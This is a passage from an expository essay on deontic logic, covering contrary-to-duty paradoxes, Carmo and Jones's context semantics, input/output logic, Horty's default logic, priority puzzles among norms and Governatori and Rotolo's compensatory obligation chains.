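The well-paid job in Lyon is better than the badly paid job in Paris, and the musician's job, which is well paid and in Paris, is not comparable with either. This ranking is transitive. The two well-paid jobs are maximal, so the graduate ought to take a well-paid job and is permitted to live in Paris. If we add the condition that the graduate lives in Paris, the Lyon job is ruled out. It was the only job better than the badly paid one, so the badly paid job becomes maximal. The graduate is then no longer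 obliged to take a well-paid job, even though living in Paris was permitted.

These results matter because moral philosophers and economists have disputed whether "at least as good as" is transitive. For someone who defines obligation by maximal worlds and allows incomparable worlds, the theorems are the same whether or not the relation is transitive.

The *interval order* condition, a weaker version of transitivity, does affect which principles are valid. It allows for differences too small to notice, so a and b can count as equally good, and so can b and c, even though a is better than c. In finite models, it validates the additional principle that if C is obligatory given "A or B", then C is obligatory given A or obligatory given B.

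Parent and Benzmüller used a theorem prover to confirm that the ranking properties they tested are sufficient for the matching axioms. The prover also found small models in which the axioms hold and the properties do not, so we can't infer from the axioms alone that a ranking has those properties.

### Carmo and Jones's contexts

Prakken and Sergot argued that contrary-to-duty reasoning needs a ranking of worlds. Carmo and Jones thought it depends instead on what is settled in a situation. Their models replace the ranking with a function that takes a *context*, a set of worlds, and gives the propositions obligatory in it. O(B|A) then requires B to be obligatory in every context within A where B is still possible.

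The language has five operators besides those of propositional logic, according to *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010). One is for conditional obligation, two are for what is fixed, and two are for what is obligatory without a condition. Factual detachment survives in two restricted forms:

- *Actual obligation:* B is actually obligatory if O(B|A) is true, A is fixed given what the agents have decided, and those decisions leave both B and ¬B possible.
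- *Ideal obligation:* B is ideally obligatory if O(B|A) is true, A is fixed whatever the agents decide, and both B and ¬B are possible in that wider sense.

Suppose Jones has decided to stay at home but could still go. His actual obligation is not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and his ideal obligation is to go and tell them. These obligations use different operators, so they do not contradict each other, and agglomeration cannot combine them into a duty to go without telling.

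As with the broken promise, it is unclear which kind of obligation, ideal or actual, should guide Jones. He cannot follow both, and if only actual obligations guide him, he escapes the duty to go by deciding to stay at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also rejects the other two answers. If neither kind guides him, the logic does not help him decide what to do, and if only ideal obligations do, it is hard to see what actual ones are for.

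In a review quoted in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Jaap Hage defended the division into two kinds because he thought a single logic could hardly describe both the ideal case and what to do in the real world without separate parts for each. That is a good reason to have two operators, but it does not help Jones choose between them.

### Explosion and the single forbidden world

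The function needs axioms, which Carmo and Jones have revised several times since 1997. The most important here are:

- (a) Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- (b) If two propositions hold in the same worlds of a context, either both are obligatory in it or neither is.
- (c) Two obligations in the same context combine into one. Later versions require that an agent be able to fulfil both.
- (d) If B is obligatory in context A, then "if A, then B" is obligatory in any wider context.
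- (e) An obligation remains in force in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it.
- (f) Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the two combined.

Kjos-Hanssen (2020) proved in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* that conditions (b), (d) and (e) together have unacceptable consequences. Let g be "Jones goes" and f be any unrelated proposition, such as "Jones paints his fence".

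1. g is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by assumption.
2. g is obligatory in the context g ∨ ¬f, by (e).
3. g ∨ f is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by (d), since "if g ∨ ¬f, then g" is equivalent to g ∨ f.
4. g ∨ f is obligatory in the context ¬g, by (e).
5. f is obligatory in the context ¬g, by (b), since g ∨ f and f hold in the same worlds when Jones does not go.

If Jones stays at home, he ought to paint his fence. The same proof with ¬f in place of f shows that he also ought not to paint it. Carmo and Jones had answered an older version of the argument by weakening (c), but this version does not use (c).

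*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, also by Kjos-Hanssen, classifies the models of the strongest 1997 system, which has (a) to (e) with (c) in its unrestricted form. If the number of worlds is finite, there are only three kinds of model. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, only what is already unavoidable in a context is obligatory. In the third, there is one forbidden world, and the only substantive obligation is to avoid it.

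The reason is a slightly more general form of the explosion. Suppose an obligation is violated in two worlds. Once the violation is settled, the explosion makes it obligatory to be in the first world and obligatory to be in the second. Axiom (c) combines these into an obligation to be in both, which is impossible and so contradicts (a). An obligation can therefore be violated in at most one world. Jones stays at home in two of Chisholm's four worlds, so the system cannot represent his duty to go.

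Carmo and Jones's latest system, from 2022, has a milder problem, which follows from (b), (e) and (f). A student can get an A, B, C or D, from best to worst. Presumably, if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C.

1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A or C, by (b).
2. If the grade is C or D, it ought to be A or C, by (b).
3. If the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, by (f).
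4. If the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, by (e), since C is still possible.
5. If the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be C, by (b).

A student who can no longer get an A is thus obliged to get a C, although a B is still possible. Kjos-Hanssen verified this argument and the classification in the proof assistant Lean.

With a ranking, B is the best of the remaining grades, so the student ought to get a B. The argument fails at step 4 because (e) is a form of strengthening the antecedent. "A or C" is obligatory at step 3 only because A is the best grade, and without A there is no reason to prefer C to B. Rational monotony would not justify the step either, because the student is not permitted to miss the A.

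Kjos-Hanssen's earlier paper suggests a repair along these lines. The function selects the ideal worlds in each context, and a proposition is obligatory if it holds in all of them. If the context narrows and at least one ideal world is still available, the ideal worlds in the new context are exactly those that remain. Lewis used the same condition in 1974 to define what he called choice functions, and proved that every choice function is equivalent to a ranking that satisfies the limit assumption, so Carmo and Jones's repaired function is also equivalent to a ranking of worlds.

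## Norms as rules without truth values

In a ranking of worlds, "Jones ought to go" is true or false, just like "Jones goes". Norms themselves do not seem to be true or false. Someone can obey or refuse the command "Close the door!", but it would make no sense to call it false. Logicians usually call an inference valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, so commands could be neither premises nor conclusions. Yet anyone can infer "Help on Friday" from "Keep your promises" and "You promised to help on Friday". The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described this problem in 1937, and philosophers now call it Jørgensen's dilemma.

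The most common answer, according to Broersen and colleagues, is to separate norms from statements about norms. The order "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, but "John ought to leave the room" can be a true description of John's situation if someone with authority has ordered him out. Deontic logic would then be about such descriptions. But as Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, their truth depends on which norms exist, and the usual models contain no norms, only worlds ranked as better or worse. Lewis left open where his ranking came from. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, starts from the norms instead.

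### From facts to obligations

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case when the condition holds. An unconditional norm has the form (⊤, x), where ⊤ is any logical truth. Both a and x are ordinary sentences with truth values, but the pair is not a sentence, so it cannot be negated or joined to another pair by "or". *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) compares logic to a secretarial assistant, who prepares the facts before they reach the norms and unpacks what comes out.

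Let G be a set of norms and A a set of facts. The simplest operation, called *simple-minded output*, is

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in propositional logic. G(Cn(A)) contains the second part of each norm whose condition is in Cn(A). The output, Cn(G(Cn(A))), is everything that follows from these second parts. Given the facts A, the statement "According to G, it ought to be that x" is true if x is in the output.

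Suppose a host has three rules: if Ann comes to dinner, cook rice; if Bob comes to dinner, cook rice; and if you cook rice, rinse it first. Given that Ann is coming, simple-minded output contains "you cook rice". It does not contain "you rinse the rice", because cooking rice is an obligation but not yet a fact. If the host knows only that Ann or Bob is coming, the output contains only logical truths, because neither "Ann comes" nor "Bob comes" follows from what the host knows.

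Three inference rules generate the same results as the formula:

- *Strengthening the input:* from (a, x), infer (b, x) if b implies a.
- *Conjoining outputs:* from (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x ∧ y).
- *Weakening the output:* from (a, x), infer (a, y) if x implies y.

The last two rules are agglomeration and inheritance for conditional norms, so Ross's paradox returns. Gabbay and colleagues include a variant without the third rule for those who object to this.

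*Basic output*, out₂, allows reasoning by cases. Its output is whatever the norms yield under every complete description of a world in which the facts hold. This adds the rule OR: from (a, x) and (b, x), infer (a ∨ b, x). *Reusable output*, out₃, treats obligations as further facts and applies the norms again until nothing new appears. This adds the rule of cumulative transitivity (CT): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y). The fourth operation, out₄, does both.

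| Operation | Added rules | Obligations if Ann comes | Obligations if Ann or Bob comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded, out₁ | None | Cook rice | None |
| Basic, out₂ | OR | Cook rice | Cook rice |
| Reusable, out₃ | CT | Cook rice and rinse it | None |
| Reusable basic, out₄ | OR and CT | Cook rice and rinse it | Cook rice and rinse it |

All four operations include factual detachment, and the reusable ones add deontic detachment. Pigozzi and van der Torre retell two examples from Makinson that suggest deontic detachment suits some sets of norms but not others. Instructions to authors may require 12-point type on pages of a certain size, and 10-point references in any paper set in 12-point type. An author with pages of that size can safely conclude that the references should be in 10-point type. But suppose John owes Peter $1,000 and so ought to pay him, and if John pays, Peter ought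 to write a receipt. Under reusable output, Peter ought to write a receipt even before John has paid anything. Makinson attributed the problem to the passage of time and to the two duties belonging to different people.

None of the four operations automatically turns facts into obligations. If Ann is coming to dinner, it does not follow that she ought to come. Input/output logic therefore has no counterpart to O(A|A), a theorem of the ranking systems which implies that, given a murder, there ought to be a murder. Adding every pair (a, a) to G would bring it back, but basic and reusable basic output would then reduce to ordinary logic, with each norm (a, x) treated as the sentence "if a, then x".

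### Cutting back the norms

Let g again be "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". Chisholm's story has the norms G = {(⊤, g), (g, t), (¬g, ¬t)} and the fact ¬g.

The operations defined so far handle the story badly. The fact ¬g triggers the first and third norms, so simple-minded and basic output contain both g and ¬t. Under these operations, Jones ought to go without telling anyone, which is the pragmatic oddity. *Constrained I/O logics* (Parent and van der Torre, 2015) shows that the reusable operations do even worse, because they feed g back in alongside the fact ¬g, and the contradiction makes every sentence obligatory.

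Makinson and van der Torre's solution is to remove just enough norms to prevent this. *Constrained output* takes four steps:

1. Find the subsets of G whose output is consistent with the facts.
2. Keep only the maximal ones, to which no further norm from G can be added without losing consistency.
3. Compute the output of each maximal subset.
4. Keep either the obligations that all these outputs share (*skeptical* output) or those that appear in at least one of them (*credulous* output).

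In Chisholm's story, any subset that includes (⊤, g) has g in its output, which contradicts the fact that Jones does not go, so this norm has to be removed. The other two norms can stay, because ¬g triggers only (¬g, ¬t), and ¬t is consistent with ¬g. The only maximal subset is therefore {(g, t), (¬g, ¬t)}, and its output is ¬t with its logical consequences. Under both skeptical and credulous output, Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

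If Jones does go, no norm has to be removed, and he ought to go and tell his neighbours he is coming. None of the three norms is redundant, because each makes a difference in some situation. The two conditional norms have the same form. If Jones does not go, the pragmatic oddity no longer arises, because g is not in the output. When factual and deontic detachment conflict, factual detachment takes precedence.

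Forrester's murder story works less well. Its norms are "do not murder" and "if you murder, murder gently". Once Smith commits the murder, only the second norm remains, and the output is that he ought to murder gently. This is consistent, but weakening the output also gives the conclusion that he ought to murder. Writing the second norm as "if you murder, be gentle" avoids this conclusion, because being gentle does not imply murdering.

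The method also assumes that the facts are settled. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* traces this assumption to Hansson's view that what has happened cannot be undone, so obligations must fit it. If Jones is at home with the car outside and could still go, removing the norm that requires him to go is premature. The logic cannot determine whether a fact is settled, so whoever supplies the facts has to decide.

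### Two norms in conflict

Suppose Sartre's student is under two unconditional norms, one to join the Free French and one not to. With j for "the student joins", G = {(⊤, j), (⊤, ¬j)}, and there are no relevant facts. Together, the norms produce a contradiction and hence deontic explosion. Each norm alone has a consistent output, so the maximal subsets of G with consistent output are {(⊤, j)} and {(⊤, ¬j)}. In Chisholm's story, the fact that Jones stays at home determined which norm to remove, but no fact does so here.

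Skeptical output contains only logical truths, because nothing else follows both from j and from ¬j. Credulous output contains j and ¬j but not their conjunction, because no single subset yields both. Neither output includes an obligation for the student to burn down the town hall. For unconditional norms like these, credulous output gives the same results as van Fraassen's more elaborate account of commands, so the Smith argument is valid here too when its premises are the norms themselves.

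The twins example shows the difference between the two versions more clearly. The norms are "save the first twin" and "save the second twin", and the rescuer's inability to save both is a settled fact. Again there are two maximal subsets. Under skeptical output, she ought to save one or the other, which is the disjunctive reply to moral dilemmas. Under credulous output, she ought to save the first and she ought to save the second. The logic can express both positions but gives no reason to prefer either. If one norm is more important than the other, a priority ranking can select one of the subsets.

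### Finding the violated norm

The constrained output includes Jones's obligation not to telephone, but not his duty to go. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, notes that violated obligations are missing from the output although they are in principle still in force. Parent and van der Torre call this the violation detection problem. It affects every violation, because the method only keeps obligations that are consistent with the facts. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, ought to apologise if you break it, and ought to be ashamed if you break it and do not apologise. If it is settled that you have neither kept the promise nor apologised, the output contains only the obligation to be ashamed, so a court could not use it to impose a penalty for each breach.

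A defender can reply that the norms are still in G, and that the unconstrained output shows which obligations the facts violate. For Jones, unconstrained simple-minded output contains g, and the facts contain ¬g, so he has violated a duty to go. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) defines violations as facts whose negation is in the output. On this view, constrained output guides Jones's next action, and unconstrained output is used to judge what he has already done.

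However, the comparison is useless when the unconstrained output contains everything. Under the reusable operations, Jones's staying at home makes every sentence obligatory. If it is raining, "it is not raining" is in the output, so the rain counts as a violation. Switching to simple-minded output solves this for Jones but not for Smith, because once he commits murder, the two norms about it contradict each other under all four operations.

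A safer method is to check one norm at a time and count (a, x) as violated if the facts imply both a and ¬x. On this test, Smith has violated "do not murder" but not "if you murder, murder gently". Jones has violated his duty to go but not the norm about telling his neighbours, since its condition does not hold. This seems better than the result in the ranking systems, where Jones also violates an unconditional duty to tell them. But if the facts imply only that someone has broken one of two norms, and not which one, the test counts neither as violated.

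Another approach puts the missing information into the logical language. *Adaptive logic characterizations of input/output logic* (2016) translates the input/output systems into a modal language with extra operators, which can express violations and sanctions.

### Two wordings of one rule

Makinson and van der Torre themselves raised a different doubt, using Prakken and Sergot's cottage example. The regulations are "there must be no fence and no dog" and "if there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign", and there is a dog. The first norm has to be dropped, and the output is that there must be a fence and a sign.

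The owner's duties change if the first norm is split into "there must be no fence" and "there must be no dog", although the two versions of the regulations seem to demand exactly the same things. Only the norm against dogs now contradicts the facts. The norm against fences conflicts with the norm that requires a fence and a sign, so there are two maximal subsets. Skeptical output no longer requires a fence, only that there be either no fence or a warning sign.

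Leaving a norm unsplit sometimes removes too many obligations. If "no fence and no dog" is the only norm, having a dog cancels all of it, so nothing forbids the owner from building a fence. Splitting the norm preserves the duty to have no fence. One could split every such norm automatically before applying the logic, but Makinson and van der Torre thought this looked "suspiciously like hacking" and doubted that it would suit other examples of the same form.

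Sensitivity to wording can be useful. A legislature may intend two requirements to apply only together, and a set of norms can record this, while a ranking of worlds cannot. But the drafter then has to know that joining the requirements with "and" instead of writing two separate clauses can change what people must do after a breach.

Other approaches change the inference rules rather than the set of norms. The unconstrained logic derives the unwanted duty to have no fence by weakening "no fence and no dog" to "no fence" and then strengthening the input to include a dog. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* uses a variant of simple-minded output that replaces the second step with a weaker rule. Dropping that step entirely would also block many harmless inferences.

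### Computational cost

For all four unconstrained operations, deciding whether a sentence is in the output is coNP-complete. This is about as hard as deciding whether a formula is a theorem of propositional logic, for which no known method is fast in every case. Constrained output is harder because a program also has to determine which norms to keep, and twenty norms have more than a million subsets. Steen reports that the credulous and skeptical versions are complete for the two classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, NP^NP and coNP^NP. No known method for either version would be fast in every case, even with a subroutine that instantly decided propositional consistency.

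These results concern checking a single sentence. As Steen points out, an agent in a new situation needs a list of its obligations, and if it could only test sentences one by one, it would have to guess which to test and might miss an important one. The output is infinite because it includes all logical consequences, but a finite set of formulas can represent it. Steen's program *rio* computes such a set by solving a series of satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true. It covers eight output operations, each in a skeptical and a credulous version. Steen tried it on small examples. A realistic norm base can be much larger. The DAPRECO knowledge base, for instance, encodes much of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in a more expressive variant of input/output logic.

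## Overridden obligations and priorities among norms

When two norms conflict, constrained output gives no reason to remove one and keep the other. People often have such a reason. For example, the need to help a choking child overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

W. D. Ross (not the Ross of the letter paradox) described such cases using the term *prima facie duty*. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be a duty proper if it were not also of another such kind. Going to lunch keeps a promise but also abandons a choking child, so it is a prima facie duty and not a duty proper.

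Ross remarked that someone who justifiably breaks a promise still recognizes a prima facie duty to keep it (quoted in Parent and van der Torre 2017, *Detachment in Normative Systems*). This helps explain why you owe your friend a phone call. It also explains why an overridden duty can come back into force. Normally you should not take a child's unattended bicycle. If an elderly neighbour collapses and the nearest phone is a block away, you should take it and ride for help. But if you are not going to ride for help, you should not take the bicycle.

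People can also abuse an override. Parent and van der Torre describe a guest who has promised to go to a birthday party but does not want to stay. She leaves her coffee machine on at home so that she can later leave the party to prevent a disaster. By then she really should go home, but she did wrong by creating the conflict.

### Reasoning that new information can defeat

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. But we withdraw the conclusion of "You promised, so you ought to go to lunch" when we hear about the child. Philosophers call such reasoning *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that the premises of a good defeasible argument support its conclusion but can be true when the conclusion is false. Plato's *Republic* contains an early example about norms: you ought to return what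 you have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

To decide which of two conflicting norms yields, we have to rank them, and there are several usual grounds for doing so. A specific rule normally overrides a general one, so a rule that guests eat asparagus with their fingers overrides the rule against eating that way. A colonel's order overrides a major's because the colonel has more authority. A later statute usually overrides an earlier one, and saving a life is more important than keeping a lunch appointment. Governatori's defeasible deontic logic also ranks rules, and designers of learning agents can enforce a ranking with penalties of different sizes.

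These grounds can conflict. Suppose an old national statute requires something that a new local bylaw forbids. Ranking by authority puts the statute first, while ranking by recency puts the bylaw first. Someone then has to rank the grounds themselves, for instance by deciding that authority matters more than recency.

### Horty's default logic

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses default logic, a formal theory of defeasible rules, to explain how reasons support actions. A *default* has a condition X and a conclusion Y, so we can write it as a pair (X, Y), like a norm in input/output logic. An agent has a set of facts and a set of defaults, and some defaults may be stronger than others.

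The agent has to decide which defaults to act on. Let S be any set of defaults that the agent is considering, and let the *premises* be the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in S. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, defines the following notions relative to S:

- (X, Y) is *triggered* if the premises imply X.
- (X, Y) is *conflicted* if the premises imply ¬Y.
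- (X, Y) is *defeated* if there is a stronger triggered default whose conclusion implies ¬Y.
- (X, Y) is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set S of defaults is *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to S. An agent who settles on a stable set has no reason to add a default or drop one.

For the lunch example, let d1 be the default "if you promised, go to lunch" and d2 the default "if your child is choking, go to the hospital and miss lunch". You promised, and your child is choking, so both are triggered whichever set you consider. There are four sets to check:

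| Set S | Binding defaults if neither is stronger | Binding defaults if d2 is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | d1 and d2 | d2 |
| d1 | d1 | None |
| d2 | d2 | d2 |
| d1 and d2 | None | None |

If neither default is stronger, there are two stable sets, one with each default, because acting on either one makes the other conflicted. If d2 is stronger, it defeats d1, so the set with d1 alone is no longer stable. The only stable set then contains d2, so you ought to go to the hospital.

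A default such as "if you pay, pay" can support itself. The set containing it is stable even if nothing else requires you to pay, because the default's own conclusion triggers it. Horty excludes such circular sets with a further condition. There may also be no stable set. Suppose a soldier has an order to light the stove and a stronger order to put it out whenever it is lit. Acting on the first order triggers the second, which defeats the first, but without the first nothing triggers the second. Horty suggests restricting the rules to avoid such cycles, changing the definition, or accepting that some sets of rules have no solution.

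The facts also need to be kept separate from the obligations. Horty adds the facts to the conclusions of a stable set to obtain an *extension*, which contains everything that follows from both. If everything in an extension counted as obligatory, it would be obligatory for your child to choke, because that is one of the facts. Input/output logic avoids this by leaving the facts out of the output.

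A stronger norm can override a weaker one by excluding it from consideration rather than by requiring the opposite. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to perform an act, a major forbids it, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The colonel's order neither requires nor forbids the act, but it removes the major's order from consideration, so the soldier ought to obey the captain. Horty represents this by stating that a default is *out*, so it cannot be triggered. Some promises work the same way. In Joseph Raz's example, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. The harm that private schools do to public education, however serious, then has no bearing on his choice.

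### When neither duty is stronger

If there are two stable sets, the answer to what the agent ought to do can be credulous or skeptical, as with constrained output. In the lunch example without a ranking, the credulous answer is that you ought to go to lunch and that you ought to go to the hospital. The skeptical answer is only that you ought to do one or the other.

Horty points out that a credulous policy is much more sensible for duties than for beliefs. In the standard example about belief, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, but it would be crazy to conclude both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not. But two people can both have a claim on your time. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* also adopts the credulous policy for norms, on the ground that a skeptical one would exclude viable obligations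 too early.

The skeptical answer also has a weakness, which Horty illustrates with an inheritance. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, but you can afford the yacht only if you inherit half a million dollars. Each of your parents has that much. Your brother says that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. They contradict each other, but on either account you inherit half a million. Paying the deposit would still be rash, because both of them may be wrong.

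"You ought to go to lunch or to the hospital" is a conclusion of the same kind, since each extension supports it for a different reason. But the objection seems weaker here, because the promise and the child's need are both real claims on you, not reports that might be false. Someone who stays at home satisfies neither. The credulous answer is useful for identifying the people to whom you may owe an explanation, and the skeptical answer for identifying what you have no excuse for leaving undone.

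Ranking norms individually can also leave open how to weigh one norm against several. Parent and van der Torre consider one important duty that conflicts with two less important ones. By Horty's definition, the strongest duty defeats each of the others, and would still do so if there were a hundred. This is reasonable when the ranking reflects authority, since a hundred captains cannot overrule a colonel, but less so when it reflects importance, since a hundred small promises may together matter more than one larger one.

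### The order puzzle

Horty also devised an example in which the ranking is complete and the right answer is still in dispute. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, use it to compare three procedures. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers:

- The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders that the heating be on in winter.
- The Major, who wants to save energy, orders that the window be closed in winter.
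- The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on.

The Colonel outranks the Major, who outranks the Captain. O'Reilly can obey any two of the orders but not all three.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition holds, unless this would produce a contradiction. At the start, the Colonel's order does not apply, because nothing yet requires the heating to be on. Greedy applies the Major's order and then the Captain's. The Colonel's order now applies, but it contradicts the Major's, so Greedy skips it. Under Greedy, O'Reilly ought to turn the heating on and keep the window closed.

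*Reduction* starts with a guess about the final list of obligations. It takes every order whose condition holds given the facts and the guess, drops the condition, and applies Greedy to the result. If the output matches the guess, the guess is a solution. Suppose the guess is that the heating should be on and the window open. All three orders then apply. Greedy takes the Colonel's first, skips the Major's and adds the Captain's, so the output matches the guess. If the guess is instead that the heating should be on and the window closed, the same three orders apply, so the output is the same and doesn't match the guess.

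*Optimization* goes through the orders from highest to lowest and keeps each one that O'Reilly can obey together with those already kept. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heating off, so optimization drops the Captain's order. Of the remaining two, only the Major's applies, and O'Reilly ought to keep the window closed.

| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order that O'Reilly disobeys |
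|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Closed | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | On | Open | The Major's |
| Optimization | No duty to turn it on | Closed | The Captain's, if he leaves it off |

Horty's definitions give the same answer as Reduction, since the Captain's and Colonel's orders form the only stable set.

Liao and colleagues trace the difference between Greedy and Reduction to two ways of ranking arguments. One argument goes from winter to heating to an open window, and the opposing argument goes directly from winter to a closed window. If an argument is as strong as its last step, the longer one has the Colonel's authority and wins, but if an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, the longer one has the Captain's authority and loses.

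Each result can look wrong. Greedy makes O'Reilly disobey the most senior officer, which he could have avoided by ignoring the most junior one. Reduction makes him disobey the Major, although the Colonel's order would not have applied if he had disobeyed the Captain. Optimization avoids both problems, but it cancels an order that does not directly contradict either of the others.

I find Optimization the most convincing for deciding what to do. Parent and van der Torre support it with a medical example. A treatment protocol recommends chemotherapy for a patient, and this recommendation outranks a weaker rule against it. A still stronger rule requires doctors who give chemotherapy to keep the patient's white blood cell count at a safe level with a drug. If they cannot, practitioners postpone the chemotherapy, because giving it would make them violate the most important rule. Optimization gives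 the same result, but under Horty's definitions they should go ahead, because the recommendation outranks the only rule that directly contradicts it.

The same pattern of reasoning gives a different result for beliefs. If we think that students are usually adults and that adults usually have jobs, and we meet a student without a job, we still conclude that the student is an adult, even though this makes the student an exception to the generalization about adults. The results differ because people can avoid a duty by avoiding its condition, but refusing to believe that a generalization applies does not make it true. Broersen and colleagues left open whether tools designed for defeasible belief suit obligations, and the chemotherapy example suggests that they need adjustment.

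### Is a breach an exception?

Chisholm's paradox seems well suited to defeasible reasoning. By default, Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. When we learn that he is staying at home, we withdraw this conclusion and infer that he ought not to tell them. Daniel Bonevac argued in 1998 that the paradox is a case of such defeat, and that logicians therefore do not need a special operator for conditional obligation to solve it.

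This account seems right about the telephone call. Jones's duty to tell his neighbours depended on his going, and nobody would blame him for failing to announce a visit he was not going to make. But nothing overrides his duty to go, and his neighbours can rightly complain that he violated it. In the same way, a driver who exceeds the speed limit still ought to obey it. Prakken and Sergot used their cottage rules to make the same objection to other proposals of this kind.

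Horty's definitions can distinguish violated norms from overridden ones. When Jones stays at home, the default that he should go is conflicted, because the facts contradict it, but it is not defeated, because no stronger default requires him to stay. In the lunch example, the duty to the child defeats the promise. We can therefore count a triggered norm as violated if the facts contradict it and nothing defeats it. A list of binding defaults is not enough to draw this distinction, because it omits both violated and overridden norms.

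A logic that ranks rules by specificity can easily miss this distinction. Parent and van der Torre keep the cottage's ban on fences and the rule that any fence must be white, but replace the seaside exception with a rule that if there is a dog, there must be a white fence. Both white-fence rules have narrower conditions than the ban and require something it forbids. A logic that always prefers the more specific rule will therefore treat both as exceptions to the ban, and wrongly find no violation when an owner has a white fence but no dog.

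Parent and van der Torre describe a logic with an extra condition to prevent this. A specific rule overrides a general one only if someone in the specific situation could still comply with the general one:

| General rule | Specific rule | Is compliance with the general rule still possible? | Status of the specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not eat with your fingers | If you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers | Yes, with a fork | Exception |
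| No fence | If there is a dog, have a white fence | Yes, by having a dog and no fence | Exception |
| No fence | If there is a fence, it must be white | No | Contrary-to-duty obligation |

The test works for these rules, but not for all rules. Suppose the regulations also require owners to preserve any historic fence. An owner who preserves a historic fence cannot also obey the rule against fences, so the test classifies the preservation rule as a contrary-to-duty obligation and the owner as a violator. But the preservation rule is surely meant as an exception. It has the same logical form as "if there is a fence, it must be white", but the two differ in what the lawmaker accepts.

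Prakken and Sergot distinguish contrary-to-duty rules from exceptions. Someone deciding how to kill takes the killing as given. A lawmaker can anticipate that choice and regulate it without accepting it, whereas granting an exception means accepting the situation. A contrary-to-duty rule also does not automatically override other norms. "If you kill, offer a cigarette first" takes a violation of the ban on killing as given, but it may still conflict with a separate ban on offering cigarettes. Prakken and Sergot argue that, on one reading of the rule, a lawmaker who regulates killings must respect that second ban.

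### Norms with an "unless" clause

If form and specificity do not reveal which rules are exceptions, whoever writes the norms can state the exceptions explicitly. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan used obligations of the form "A ought to be the case if B is the case, unless C is the case" and applied them to contrary-to-duty paradoxes.

Mario Piazza and Andrea Sabatini develop a similar idea in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*. One of their examples is the Jewish rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night. Each line of a proof lists the conditions that must be derivable for the norms used so far to apply, in this case that the person is a man and is praying. It also lists what must not be derivable, in this case that it is night. A reader can therefore check whether a conclusion is sound by comparing its lists with what the facts and norms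 imply. Each norm has its own constraints, whereas in Makinson and van der Torre's constrained output one set of constraints covers all the norms.

The proofs also distinguish facts, obligations and permissions, so they can represent a violation, in which "there is a fence" is a fact and "there is no fence" is an obligation. In the cottage example, the drafter can add "unless there is a dog" and "unless the fence is historic" to the general ban on fences. The ban has no exception for ordinary fences, so it still applies to an owner who simply puts one up.

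However, that owner's obligations to have no fence and to have a white fence contradict each other. If the norms are subject only to the usual consistency requirement, the two obligations belong to different extensions. A credulous reasoner accepts both, just as in a dilemma, and needs another source for the information that the white fence is only the better way of breaking the rule.

Explicit exceptions also make it harder to change the rules. In Horty's logic, a new norm can defeat an old one if it has higher priority. Piazza and Sabatini prove that after a norm is added to their system, every previously acceptable set of obligations is still contained in some acceptable set. A lawmaker who wants a new rule to cancel an old one therefore has to add an "unless" clause to the old rule.

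## Programs that compute compensatory obligations

An "unless" clause can record that a rule has an exception, but not that a white fence is only the second-best way to treat a rule against fences. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, wrote this order into the rule itself. In their logic, the conclusion of a rule can be a chain,

b₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ b₃.

The first link, b₁, is the primary obligation. If someone violates it, b₂ becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. If they violate b₂ as well, b₃ becomes obligatory.

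The logic can build chains from separate norms. From "if A, then B ought to be the case" and "if A and not B, then C ought to be the case", it derives "if A, then B ⊗ C". An ordinary "or" would lose the order. In propositional logic, "B, or if not B then C" is equivalent to "B or C", so paying a fine would count as no worse than obeying the law. Repeating an obligation later in a chain adds nothing, since B cannot make up for the failure of B.

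In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, the second obligation in a chain never cancels the first, and someone who fulfils only the second has done less than the norm ideally requires. So although they call a contrary-to-duty obligation a special kind of exception, they avoid the mistake that Prakken and Sergot warned against. A better objection to their logic is that not every contrary-to-duty obligation compensates for a violation. Their method of building chains would join "do not murder" to "if you murder, murder gently", which wrongly treats gentleness as compensation for the murder. It is safer to let the drafter decide which duties belong in a chain and which need separate rules.

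### How a proof works

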